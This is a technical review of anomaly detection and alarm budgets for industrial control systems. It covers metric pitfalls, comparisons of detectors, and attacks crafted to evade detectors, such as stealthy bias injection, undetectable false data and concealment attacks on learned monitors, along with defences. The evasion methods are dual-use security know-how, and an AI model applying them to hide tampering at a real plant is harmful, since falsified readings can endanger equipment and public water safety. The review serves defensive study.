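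On recordings from an industrial testbed called HAI, the rule-based detector that Kampourakis and colleagues built raised 20 false alarm events across five files. An isolation forest raised 328 and an autoencoder 723, with alarms grouped into events the same way. (The study's comparison table gives 4 for the rule-based detector, but that is an average per file, while the other two figures are totals.) The rule-based detector caught an average of only 57% of the attacks in a file, while the others caught nearly all. The rule-based detector also took an average of 77 steps to respond, which would be 39 minutes at the plant. But on a second dataset, from a water distribution system, the autoencoder raised 2 false alarm events and the rule-based detector raised 21, and both caught 60% of the attacks.

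### What a control room can handle

Norms for alarms in process plants are set out in the standards IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2 and in a guide from EEMUA, a British association of companies that use engineering equipment. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the main figures. The long-term target is about one alarm every ten minutes at each operator's console, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor, and more than ten is a flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 an hour as the most that the standards consider manageable over the long term, but its *Facts at your Fingertips* reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical plants.

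The number of false alarms from a new detector can understate the work they create for operators. If the allowance is one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, three false alarms would use up 2% of it and 29 would use up 20%. The standards define an alarm as a signal that needs a particular action from the operator. "Level high in tank 3" usually has a known remedy, whereas "unusual combination of readings" starts an investigation. If each investigation takes half an hour, including a hand sample from the river, three false alarms a day take an hour and a half and 29 take more than 14 hours.

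False alarms can lead people to ignore alerts. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) reports interviews with staff at several companies about how they detect anomalies in running systems. Five interviewees complained of false positives from a commercial monitoring product, and three of them said they had started ignoring its e-mails. The IChemE Safety Centre likewise warns that operators who get poor alarms on a normal day form a habit of ignoring them.

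The remedies for nuisance alarms also apply to learned detectors. For an alarm that switches on and off repeatedly, the IChemE guidance suggests a short delay and a deadband, which works like the two thresholds. It advises plants to start with the few alarms that repeat most often. At the works, one badly mounted flow meter might cause half of the false alarms, and a technician could fix it in an afternoon. The guidance says its targets suit large plants with central control rooms, so a small water works should set its own. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide (2024).

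Before anyone compares detectors, the works should therefore set a single alarm budget, the number of false alarms it will accept from all detectors together. If engineers gave each of the 40 sensors its own test at a 0.1% false alarm rate, the control room could get 115 false flags a day. Engineers can check the budget by running the detectors silently for a while, but if a detector raises no false alarm in 30 days, they can be 95% confident only that it will average fewer than one every ten days.

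### Scores that flatter a detector

Most published results give an F1 score instead of an alarm rate, and several common practices raise that score without making the detector more useful.

F1 usually counts samples, so long attacks dominate the score. Suppose a test contains one attack that lasts ten hours and nine that last ten minutes each. A detector that catches all of the long attack, none of the others and raises no false alarms has a recall of 87% and an F1 of 0.93, although it missed nine attacks out of ten. Another detector, also with no false alarms, catches all nine short attacks but only the first ten minutes of the long one. It gave a timely warning of every attack, but its F1 is 0.25.

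Researchers introduced a correction called point adjustment to deal with this. If the detector flags any sample in an attack, every sample in that attack counts as detected, because one alert may be enough for a person to react. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) includes an example in which the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 with no change to the detector.

Random guessing can score well with this adjustment. Suppose a program flags 1% of samples at random, attacks make up 12% of the data, and each attack lasts 600 samples. The program will almost certainly flag at least one sample in every attack, so its adjusted recall is nearly 100%. Its precision is 93%, because its false flags are few compared with the attack samples it gets credit for. Its F1 is 0.96, compared with 0.02 without the adjustment. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series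 Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a finding that random guessing can outscore leading models in this way. The adjustment also doesn't penalize late detection. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), an anomaly lasts seven samples, and a detector gets full recall whether it flags the first three or the last three.

Several alternatives keep the idea that one warning can be enough. When it is, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the precision of individual samples. Other variants require the detector to flag a minimum share of the attack, or to flag it within the first few samples. The time limit suits the works best, since a warning is of little use after cloudy water has left the plant.

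Better metrics can still mislead if researchers run a method many times and publish the best run. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, measured how often a random detector scored within 10% of the best real detector. With a single run, it did so on at most 11% of the data series under any of the replacement metrics. Under the affiliation-F1 metric, however, the best of three runs came that close on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 runs on 98%. Scores on metrics based on the precision-recall curve barely rose with repeated runs on nearly all the benchmarks. The area under that curve summarises precision over all levels of recall, and for a random detector it stays at about the share of samples that are anomalous, however many times the detector runs.

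Splitting the rows at random mainly hides false alarms, because normal test samples with near-copies in the training set resemble the training data more closely than next month's readings will. The Ontario Tech contamination experiment on SWaT used random splits for most of its detectors, so it probably understates how often they would raise false alarms in operation.

Choosing the threshold on the test data has a similar effect. Suppose engineers set a threshold of 5 because one in a thousand normal training samples exceeded it. The process then drifts, and 2% of normal samples in the test month exceed 5, which causes 58 false alarms a day. A researcher who can see the test labels raises the threshold to 7 and publishes a good score. Plant operators have no labels for the next month, so they keep the threshold at 5 and get those false alarms.

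### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a sodium loop

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a study from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, avoids several of these problems by fixing the false-positive rate first. It compares 11 detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, which has 53 channels of data, and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, which has 143. Both supply a reading every 30 seconds. The study's main limit on false positives is 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides on every reading.

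The detectors came from four families:

- The classical family had Hotelling's T-squared, principal component analysis (PCA), an isolation forest and change-point detection, which looks for sudden changes in how a signal behaves.
- The neural family had an autoencoder and a forecasting network.
- The dependency family had two methods that look for broken relationships between sensors.
- The causal family had three methods that try to learn which sensors influence which.

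Each detector trained only on normal data from its own process and used the same settings on both.

Blakely wrote nine artificial attacks, based on an analysis of how the sodium facility's controls could fail, and applied them to recordings of normal operation. The simulator lacked the equipment for two of them. Each attack had four levels of severity, scaled to each channel's range. The main results use the second level, at which values are far from normal but within the plant's limits, so they would not trigger a simple limit alarm. The table gives the share of attacked samples that the best detector in each family flagged within the 0.1% budget.

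| Attack | Classical, real loop | Neural, real loop | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 0.12 | not possible | not possible |
| Artificial oscillation in flow readings | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small setpoint changes that mimic an operator | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
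| Linked channels shifted so that they still agree | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Sensors pinned at abnormal values | 1.00 | 0.10 | not possible | not possible |
| Sensors made gradually noisier | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classical methods fully caught six of the seven attacks on the simulator and seven of the nine on the real loop. The neural methods did well on three or four attacks in simulation but never flagged more than 12% of attacked samples on the real loop. On the real loop, the dependency methods caught only the growing-noise attack and flagged at most 2% of samples in the others, while the causal methods fully caught two attacks.

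No detector caught the replayed readings, which look normal because they were recorded during normal operation. Detecting them requires a watermark in the pump commands or a timestamp that the attacker can't forge.

The neural results are not quite as bad as they look, because they count individual samples rather than whole attacks. If a detector flags 12% of the samples in an hour-long attack, the operator gets about 14 flags, compared with an average of 0.12 in a normal hour, so a rule that counted flags over the hour would detect the attack. If it flags only 1%, the operator gets about one flag and couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary false alarm.

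The classical results are also somewhat optimistic because they take the best of four detectors for each attack, while the neural figures take the best of two. The plant would not know in advance which detector to trust. If it ran all four classical detectors at 0.1%, it could get up to 12 false alarms a day. To stay within three, it would have to run each detector at a quarter of that rate, and some of the 1.00 figures might then fall.

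### Why some detectors miss obvious attacks

Change-point detection caught several attacks perfectly but could not detect others. Its score combines the change from one sample to the next, the change in that change, and the recent variance. Suppose a probe reads 12.1, 12.3 and 12.2, and an attacker adds 5 to every reading. The values become 17.1, 17.3 and 17.2, but the differences are still +0.2 and −0.1, and the variance is the same. On the attack that shifts linked channels by a constant amount, change-point detection had an AUC of 0.500 on the real loop at every severity, no better than chance. In a live plant the first shifted reading would stand out, but an attacker could avoid this by adding the offset slowly.

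The detector did worse than guessing on sensors pinned at a fixed value, with an AUC of about 0.44. It ranked them as more normal than healthy sensors because their readings lacked the small amount of noise that healthy sensors always have. PCA, which compares values with their usual levels, separated the same attack perfectly, a difference that an average score over all attacks would hide. A plant that keeps only two or three detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

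The pinned-sensor attack also shows that a high AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm. The autoencoder's AUC for this attack was 0.97, but at the second severity level neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the samples within the 0.1% false-alarm budget. AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag a fifth of all normal readings.

Blakely also tested an ordinary limit alarm. It raised no false alarms, but for the typical attack it flagged no samples at the first three severity levels and only 11% at the fourth, where values can go beyond the plant's limits.

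### What the sodium study leaves open

The detector rankings on the two processes partly agreed. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs switched order between the simulator and the loop. Rankings differed more between two attacks on the same process than between the two processes. Plant operators can therefore learn a little from a simulator about which detector to prefer, but they should compare detectors on many kinds of attack. The evidence for this agreement is thin, because it is no longer statistically significant when Blakely uses only the second severity level.

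Blakely set the detectors' thresholds on their training data and tested them on periods from within that same data. A flexible model such as a neural network can fit its training data closely and then give high anomaly scores to normal data from the next month, so on new data the detectors might well exceed three false alarms a day. The forecasting network also gives only one score for about every 20 readings, so at the same false-positive rate it raises fewer false alarms.

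None of the attacks adapted to the detector, as a capable attacker's would. Blakely wrote the false commands into recordings, so the controllers did not react as they would in a running plant. It is unclear whether that made the attacks easier or harder to catch. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of simulation from the difference between a chemical plant and a sodium loop.

The main limit on applying these results to other plants is that the loop rarely changed state. Of 2,796 labelled stretches of the record, 96.4% were steady running, and none were startups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. Blakely expects learned detectors to outperform the other detectors in a plant that spends much of its time in transition.

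### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, reported a headline result more favorable to neural detectors. It tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on a small distillation plant in Germany. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators and ran three processes: water alone, a mixture of butanol and water, and a family of chemicals called OME. The anomalies were faults such as clogging, overheating and operator errors, some of which the team caused on purpose. Each method had up to 24 hours of computing time to find good settings.

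The 30 methods averaged an F1 of 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and 0.532 on the real plant. No method exceeded 0.718 on any of the real processes. Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop more to the data than to the methods. In the simulator, a fault is a sudden step that lasts for the rest of the run. In the plant, faults developed over 10 to 60 minutes, the controllers partly compensated for them, and the sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier. The simulator is also too easy a test to distinguish good methods from bad ones, and the team cites a study in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it.

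Even an F1 of 0.532 may overstate detection performance. Anomalies made up a quarter to two-fifths of the test samples, and on such data a program that flags everything gets an F1 of roughly 0.40 to 0.57.

| Process | Anomalous share of test samples | F1 for flagging everything | Average F1 of 30 methods | Best deep method | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
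| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| OME | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The third column uses the ordinary F1 score, while Hartung and colleagues used a version that measures how much predicted and real anomalies overlap, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that the average method was not much better than a detector that always raises an alarm. None of these scores measures how well a method would perform at three false alarms a day.

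The study concludes that deep methods consistently beat classical ones, with a mean F1 of 0.624 against 0.562. The comparison is uneven because the deep figure averages the best method for each process, while the classical figure uses one method for all three. Choosing the best classical method for each process, as in the table above, raises the classical mean to 0.572. If one method has to serve all three processes, the best deep one averages 0.590 and the best classical one 0.562. The study also tested 26 deep methods and only four classical ones, which gave the deep group more chances to include a winner. The best deep method overall, a forecasting network, ranked first on water and butanol but 28th of 30 on OME, so a plant that chose it from results on the first two processes would have had poor detection on the third.

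The advantage disappears when the methods are compared by the area under the precision-recall curve. In the tables in the study's *Supporting Information*, the four classical methods have the highest mean of the six groups, 0.384, followed by a group with 0.364. The best classical method and the best deep method tie at 0.405.

Much the same researchers (Hartung, Franks and colleagues) had earlier compared methods on the simulator alone and called reconstruction methods, such as autoencoders, the methods of choice. On the real plant, they rank last of the six groups by mean F1, at 0.482. However, two of the eight reconstruction methods did very badly, and the other six average 0.549, about the same as the classical methods. The earlier advice was not necessarily wrong, but simulator results could not confirm it.

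Real data for such tests is becoming easier to get. *NoBOOM*, a collection of datasets from chemical processes, includes labelled data from a process operating at BASF.

### The case for learned detectors

Neural detectors did badly in the sodium study partly because Blakely chose one configuration for each and did not tune it. The autoencoder had to compress 143 channels into four numbers. A plant that tuned its detector on its own data might do better, as the 24-hour searches in the distillation study probably helped there. On clean SWaT data, the LSTM autoencoder beat PCA, but by only 0.07 in F1.

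The strongest reason to use a learned detector is a process with more than one normal state. Suppose the works draws from the river on some days, with a cloudiness of about 20, and from a reservoir on others, with a cloudiness of about 2. The average is 11. Hotelling's T-squared measures distance from the average, so it treats 11 as the most normal reading, though that reading occurs only briefly during a switch. A neural network can learn the two states separately. Two T-squared tests, one for each source, can also handle them if the engineers know which states exist and the software can identify the current one. That is easy with two states, but a plant that makes 60 products, each with a startup and a changeover, would need a great many tests.

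Neither comparison can establish how much learning helps in such a plant, because the sodium loop almost never changed state and Hartung and colleagues removed startups and shutdowns from their data.

In Blakely's timings, neural detectors took about as long as the classical methods to score the data, and the causal methods were the slowest. Speed is therefore not a serious objection to neural detectors. The more serious drawback is that the plant has to retrain, test and reapprove the detector after each major change.

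### A detector in daily use

Few companies publish results from detectors in service. Hartung and colleagues cite a review in which only 12% of the methods for processing plant data had been applied to real industrial data. One of the more detailed accounts is *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system at the French electricity company EDF. The system checks EDF's daily forecasts of the next day's electricity production, which can contain missing values, wrong units or implausible plans. It does not monitor live sensors or look for attackers.

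Each forecast is a list of 48 half-hourly values. The system computes 20 simple measures from it, such as the maximum, the average, the number of missing values and the largest jump, and compares them with three years of history. One detector scores how rare each measure is, and another scores how far it goes beyond past extremes. A model trained on expert-labelled examples combines the scores, and the system ranks the results. Staff get a short daily report of only the highest-ranked cases.

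A ranked list limits the workload because experts read only the top few entries, whatever the scores are. EDF's three datasets cover about 9,450 different series, so if the system raised an alarm for each flag, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about nine false alarms every morning, and 1% would produce about 95. With a ranked list, however, a real problem can rank too low to be read on a day when many other series score higher. Vautier and colleagues say that the volume of alarms was the main difficulty before the system was introduced, and that experts now find it easier to decide what to examine.

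The company's tests also show how much labels matter. On the main dataset, where about 5% of the labelled days were anomalous, the best standard detector working on raw values had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.23. The better of the two new detectors working on the simple measures scored 0.79. The trained model that combined both scored 0.84, while a plain average of detector scores reached only 0.15. EDF had 6,931 labelled days to learn from, including 376 anomalies. Most plants have no comparable set of labels for attacks, but they could collect fault labels as EDF does, by recording which alarms the experts confirm and which they reject.

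Most of the system's false positives come from data unlike its training data. When the team applied a model trained on the main dataset to a separate set of series from thermal power stations, its score fell by about 34%, compared with 53% for the better of the single detectors. Both figures are uncertain because the test had only 12 anomalies. EDF still starts new units on the general model because they have no labels of their own, and retrains it as the experts give their verdicts.

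The works could use a daily list like this for slow problems, such as a probe gradually getting dirty or a dose creeping upward from week to week. It would not help with the storm reading at 14:00:30, because the underdosed water would have left the plant before the list came out the next morning.

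## Attacks shaped to avoid detection

The researchers who measured those detection rates mostly used attacks that ignored the detector, as Blakely did. An intruder who knows about the detector can look for false readings that it will accept.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Attackers differ in what they can see, what they can change and what they know about the detector. At the plant, they might include the following.

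| Attacker | Readings they can see | What they can change | What they know about the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the river intake | None | The water around one probe | Nothing |
| Intruder on one PLC | That PLC's | That PLC's readings | Perhaps that it exists |
| Intruder on one PLC who also listens to the network | All 40 | That PLC's readings | Perhaps its type |
| Intruder who can delay messages | Some or all | When readings arrive, but not their values | Perhaps its type |
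| Intruder on the site server | All 40 | Every reading that the model and the detector receive | Everything, including the threshold |

Researchers call an attacker who knows the detector's design and thresholds a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker knows only that some learned detector is running. An attacker who knows each sensor's usual range can keep false readings within it, and one who also knows the plant's physics can change linked readings together.

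It also matters whether the PLC receives the false values. An intruder who falsifies only the detector's copy can run a pump dry while the detector receives normal readings. If the PLC acts on the same false readings, they have to cause the damage and look normal at the same time. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which an attacker in this harder position found no effective false signal, even with full knowledge of the autoencoder detector and the plant's future states. Such attacks can still succeed. Urbina and colleagues pushed the water in their testbed to a damaging acidity with false readings that the PLC acted on and the detector accepted.

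### Readings that no comparison can fault

A detector compares readings with expected values, so it cannot flag false readings that a healthy plant could have produced. Suppose two filters feed one outlet pipe, and the meters show 40 and 60 cubic metres an hour through the filters and 100 at the outlet. An intruder who adds 10 to both the first filter's reading and the outlet's gets 50, 60 and 110, which still balance.

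In general, let *x* be the true flows, *H* the table of how each meter responds to them, and *z* the readings:

z = Hx + noise

The detector finds the flows that best fit the readings and raises an alarm if too much is left unexplained. If an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, the best fit moves from *x* to *x* + *c* and the unexplained part stays the same, however large *c* is. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, credit this result to Liu and colleagues' work on power grids.

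Protecting some of the meters limits the intruder. If only the outlet meter is trustworthy, the intruder can still add 10 to one filter's reading and subtract 10 from the other's. If two of the three meters are trustworthy, the intruder can change only one reading, and any change breaks the balance.

Checking readings over time can detect some attacks that single-moment checks miss. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves that a check on one moment's readings cannot detect any attack on how the process evolves. For plants described by a linear model, it also identifies exactly which attacks a check on the whole history cannot detect. An attack is undetectable if the attacked plant gives the same readings as a healthy plant that started in a different state. Because the model is linear, subtracting the healthy case from the attacked one leaves a plant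 in which the attack is acting but every sensor reads zero throughout. Control engineers call such hidden motions zero dynamics, so an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only zero dynamics.

For example, if only the outlet pipe had a meter, an intruder could overload one filter by opening its valve and closing the other's, while the meter still read 100.

An undetectable attack leaves no trace in the readings, so the plant needs a new measurement to reveal it; a lower threshold or a larger neural network cannot. A stealthy attack only has to stay below one detector's threshold, and *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) notes that a different type of detector may still catch it.

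### A bias too small to add up

The CUSUM rule, which adds up residuals and subtracts an allowance at each step, has a blind range of this kind. One version keeps a separate sum for errors in each direction, with an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a threshold of 5. If a probe reads 0.5 standard deviations too high, each sample adds 0.5 on average and the allowance removes the same amount, so the sum for high errors has no upward drift.

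The probe's ordinary noise still pushes the sum up and down, though, and the sum eventually reaches the threshold. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, these settings give a false alarm every 465 samples on average (nearly four hours at the works) when there is no bias, and an alarm after 38 samples (19 minutes) when the bias is 0.5. The detector would therefore usually catch an attacker who simply added a small amount to a genuine reading.

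An attacker who replaces the reading also controls its noise. If every false reading is exactly 0.5 above the forecast, the sum never changes and the detector raises no alarm, however long the attack lasts. A check for signals that vary too little would catch this, so a careful attacker would add artificial noise. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) warns that attackers can also coordinate small biases across several sensors.

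A smaller allowance catches smaller biases, but the threshold must then rise to keep false alarms rare, so large shifts take longer to trigger an alarm. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the shift that the plant wants to detect. The usual 0.5 therefore suits a shift of 1 standard deviation, and 0.25 would suit a shift of 0.5.

The harm a silent bias can do depends on where the forecast comes from. Suppose the usual forecast error for cloudiness is 0.1 units, so an attacker can report each reading 0.05 below its forecast without being detected. If the detector forecasts each reading from the previous one, the errors accumulate, and after an hour (120 samples) the reading can be 6 units too low. If the forecast comes from a second probe that the attacker does not control, the errors cannot accumulate, and the reading stays about 0.05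 too low.

### Rating a detector by the damage it allows

Detection rate is useless for evaluating a detector against an attacker who always stays below the threshold, because it is zero by definition. Urbina and colleagues proposed plotting the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per minute against the average time between false alarms. For each threshold, they assume an attacker who knows the detector completely and does as much damage as possible without triggering an alarm. A better detector allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

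They tried this on the acid-dosing stage of their testbed, where a pH below 5 damages membranes and pipes. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 when the detector used the best of three process models, and less than three minutes with either of the others. No model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely, so detection only delayed the attack. The published comparison also covers only settings that gave a false alarm about every two minutes or more often, which no control room would accept.

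In another stage, the PLC closes a tank's inlet when the level reading reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to hide a 0.3-metre rise to cause a spill. A test on single residuals allowed large spills unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. CUSUM could prevent a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, or eight or nine a day, but that estimate is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal running.

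The team also used recordings from a large US water utility with more than 100 controllers. Using a closely correlated signal to help forecast another reduced the damage an attacker could do, if the attacker controlled only one of the two.

Attacks on actuators, such as pumps and valves, are harder to hide than false sensor readings because the attacker cannot fully predict how the process will respond. In simulations of a power grid, actuator attacks could hold the frequency far from 60 hertz when the ordinary controller reacted only to the present error. A controller that also corrected accumulated error brought the frequency back after a temporary deviation. False sensor readings did the same lasting damage with either controller.

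The damage also depends on which model uses the readings. Chebolu and colleagues compute the smallest response that an attacker must cause in the detector for each unit of harm to a model's output:

Γ = min ‖Jb‖, over all changes *b* that do one unit of harm

Here *b* is the change in the readings that the attacker controls, and *J* is the table of how strongly the detector responds to each change. Suppose a detector responds with a strength of 1 to one kind of change and 0.01 to another. Γ is 1 if a model's output depends on the first and 0.01 if it depends on the second. In the second case, the attacker can do 100 times as much harm for the same detector response.

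They tested the measure on recordings from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels, where models predicted the condition of parts such as the pump and the cooler. A PCA detector flagged 82.8% of random falsifications of a single channel. The team then examined attacks on one to four channels. In 64.7% of the combinations of channels and predictions, some small change altered the prediction with almost no effect on the detector. Using all 85 of the detector's components removed these exact blind spots. Two neural detectors also had no exact blind spots, but the attacks still exposed 24 to 39 vulnerable combinations in each training run.

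Engineers can use Γ to decide which sensors to check first. In ten checks, ranking by Γ found a median of four combinations that an attacker could exploit, while checking in random order found none. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the readings affect the prediction, also found four. The detector flagged about 3% of normal samples, which would mean 92 false alarms a day at the works. Reducing these to a realistic number would require a higher threshold, which would make it easier for attackers to avoid detection.

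### The evasion experiments of 2019 to 2021

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on an autoencoder that monitored water distribution. The experiments used BATADAL, a simulated network with 43 variables and 14 attacks, and WADI, a real testbed in Singapore with 15 attacks and 82 sensors in use. The attacker disturbs the water supply and alters the readings sent to the SCADA system to hide the disturbance. The table gives the detector's recall, so a lower figure means a more successful attacker.

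| Attacker | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replays old values for every reading | 0 | 0.07 |
| Controls every reading and knows the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Controls every reading but does not know the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replays old values for one PLC's readings | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Controls one PLC's readings and knows the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
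| Controls one PLC's readings, sees all the others, does not know the detector | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Controls and sees only one PLC's readings, does not know the detector | 0.39 | 0.45 |

On the WADI testbed, an attacker who knew the detector reduced its recall to 0.12 by changing only 4 of the 82 readings. A black-box attacker who controlled every reading reduced recall to 0.24 with only 16 hours of recorded normal operation.

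Replay can help an attacker who controls fewer than 95% of the readings. In Erba and colleagues' simulated network, replaying one PLC's readings cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36. On WADI, replaying three or more well-chosen readings helped the attacker. The table therefore does not support their general conclusion that replay fails below 95%, and even raises more alarms, because the old values clash with the live ones.

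The team also ran the attack live on the testbed. The detector caught four of five disturbances without concealment and none with it, though this attacker controlled all the readings. The black-box method computed a set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, and the plant sent new readings every 10 seconds.

Zizzo and colleagues attacked a different kind of detector, a neural network that forecasts readings on SWaT. Their attacker knows the detector, has an accurate model of the plant, and tries to hide each attack for its whole duration. With 12 sensors monitored, the detector caught 24 of 34 attacks, and the attacker could hide 23 of those by falsifying 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, 26 signals in all, it caught 29 attacks, and the attacker hid 27 of those by falsifying 3.74 signals on average. Replaying old values required falsifying 10.26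 signals on average and failed more often. The main method's few failures came from sensor noise that the attacker could not predict.

In both studies, the attacker could change what the detector received without changing what the PLC received. This assumption fits an intruder on the site server, but not an attacker who tampers with a probe's wiring.

Real plants also run rule checks, such as requiring an inlet valve to open when a tank is low. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a neural detector and rule checks together on SWaT and WADI. Their attacker knew everything about the neural network but could learn only whether data passed the rules. The attack cut the network's accuracy by about half on average while still passing the rule checks.

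### How far physics helps

Attackers can learn the physical rules that limit their choices. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) extracts linear relationships from normal SWaT and WADI data and searches for attacks that satisfy them. A PCA detector checks similar relationships, so a stolen year of historian data would be as useful to an attacker as it is to the plant.

Attacks shaped to avoid detection also weaken detectors on simulated power grids. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) limits the attacker to physically possible states, but the detector's F1, averaged over the normal and attack classes, still fell from 0.97 to 0.33. If half of the test cases were attacks, a detector that labeled every case normal would also score 0.33.

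*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) compares eight attacks and ten learned detectors. Detectors with built-in physical checks did best, and the strongest missed only 10.8% of attacks on average. But it missed 73.8% of the attacks generated by a neural network trained to produce physically consistent readings. A plant that chose its detector by average miss rate would be poorly prepared for the most evasive attacks.

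Rules can also check only what the plant measures. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which rules extracted automatically from SWaT data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The others affected stages without the necessary meters or stayed within normal noise. These attacks were not designed to satisfy the rules.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews recent evasion work and finds that researchers mostly use physics to make attacks more convincing, and that none measure how much a strict conservation law reduces the attacker's options. The filter example suggests that this reduction varies greatly between plants, depending on which meters the attacker can reach.

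### Cameras and altered images

Images from an inspection camera can't be checked against a conservation law. Researchers have proposed many detectors for altered images, such as one that compares a photograph with a blurred copy. Many of these did well at first because their designers tested them on images made to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Against the blurring method, for example, the attacker looks for changes that still fool the classifier after blurring. A photograph has so many pixels that plenty of images usually meet both conditions.

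In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten published detectors by tailoring their attacks to each one. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues did the same to thirteen defences, although many of the designers had already tried such attacks on their own work. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study of industry practice, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) also note that such detectors are brittle.

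Researchers now expect designers to attack the classifier and the detector together, and Chebolu and colleagues confirm every failure they report against their complete system. Some defences offer a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, but the proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker on the part. For industrial sensor data, *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* found only one guarantee of this kind, and it was not based on a physical law. A factory should therefore use an image detector against faults and careless attackers, and rely on protecting the camera and its connection against skilled attackers.

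### Independent sensors and authenticated readings

The most reliable defence against coordinated false readings is an instrument the attacker does not control. In Zizzo and colleagues' first experiment, an attacker had to falsify an average of 1.4 sensors to hide attacks that showed up on fewer than six sensors, and 5.63 to hide attacks that showed up on six or more. Chebolu and colleagues also studied a model that predicts crop yields from five data sources. Six of the 31 possible combinations of sources let an attacker change the prediction undetected. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced the six to two, and adding a check on the area planted removed the remaining two.

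With three independent probes in the river, the works can outvote one false reading, but not two that agree. The probes should report through different PLCs, because an intruder on one PLC could otherwise falsify all the readings. Each extra probe costs money to buy and calibrate, and harmless disagreements between probes cause more false alarms.

Authentication makes it harder to falsify readings in transit. The sensor or PLC attaches a code to each message that only a holder of the secret key can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. Erba and colleagues note that full authentication would stop their attack between the plant and the detector, but would burden normal operations. Many field devices are decades old and do not support it, so the plant might have to replace controllers that otherwise run well. Authentication also fails if the intruder controls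 the sending PLC or the detector's own server, or warms the thermometer with a lamp.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) studies an attacker who changes the arrival times of network messages but not the values in them. A code computed from the values alone would not reveal this attack, so the code should also cover a timestamp and a message number, and the receiver should check both. This requires accurate clocks throughout the plant, and network congestion will cause some false alarms.

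### Test signals in the plant's own commands

Authenticated timestamps also stop an intruder from replaying old messages. If the equipment cannot provide them, the plant can watermark its commands with a private random signal. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) uses this method.

Suppose the works nudges its dosing pump up or down at random, written as *e* = +1 or −1, and the pump's flow meter responds by half the size of its usual noise. The software multiplies each residual *r* by the nudge that should have affected it and averages the products over *n* samples:

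W = (1/n) Σ eₜrₜ

With live readings, *W* settles near 0.5. A recording is unrelated to the new nudges, so *W* settles near 0. After about 170 samples, a cutoff halfway between these values would give roughly one false alarm per thousand tests and miss a recording about as rarely. Collecting them takes about three minutes with a reading every second, or 85 minutes with one every 30 seconds. A watermark half as strong would need nearly four times as many samples.

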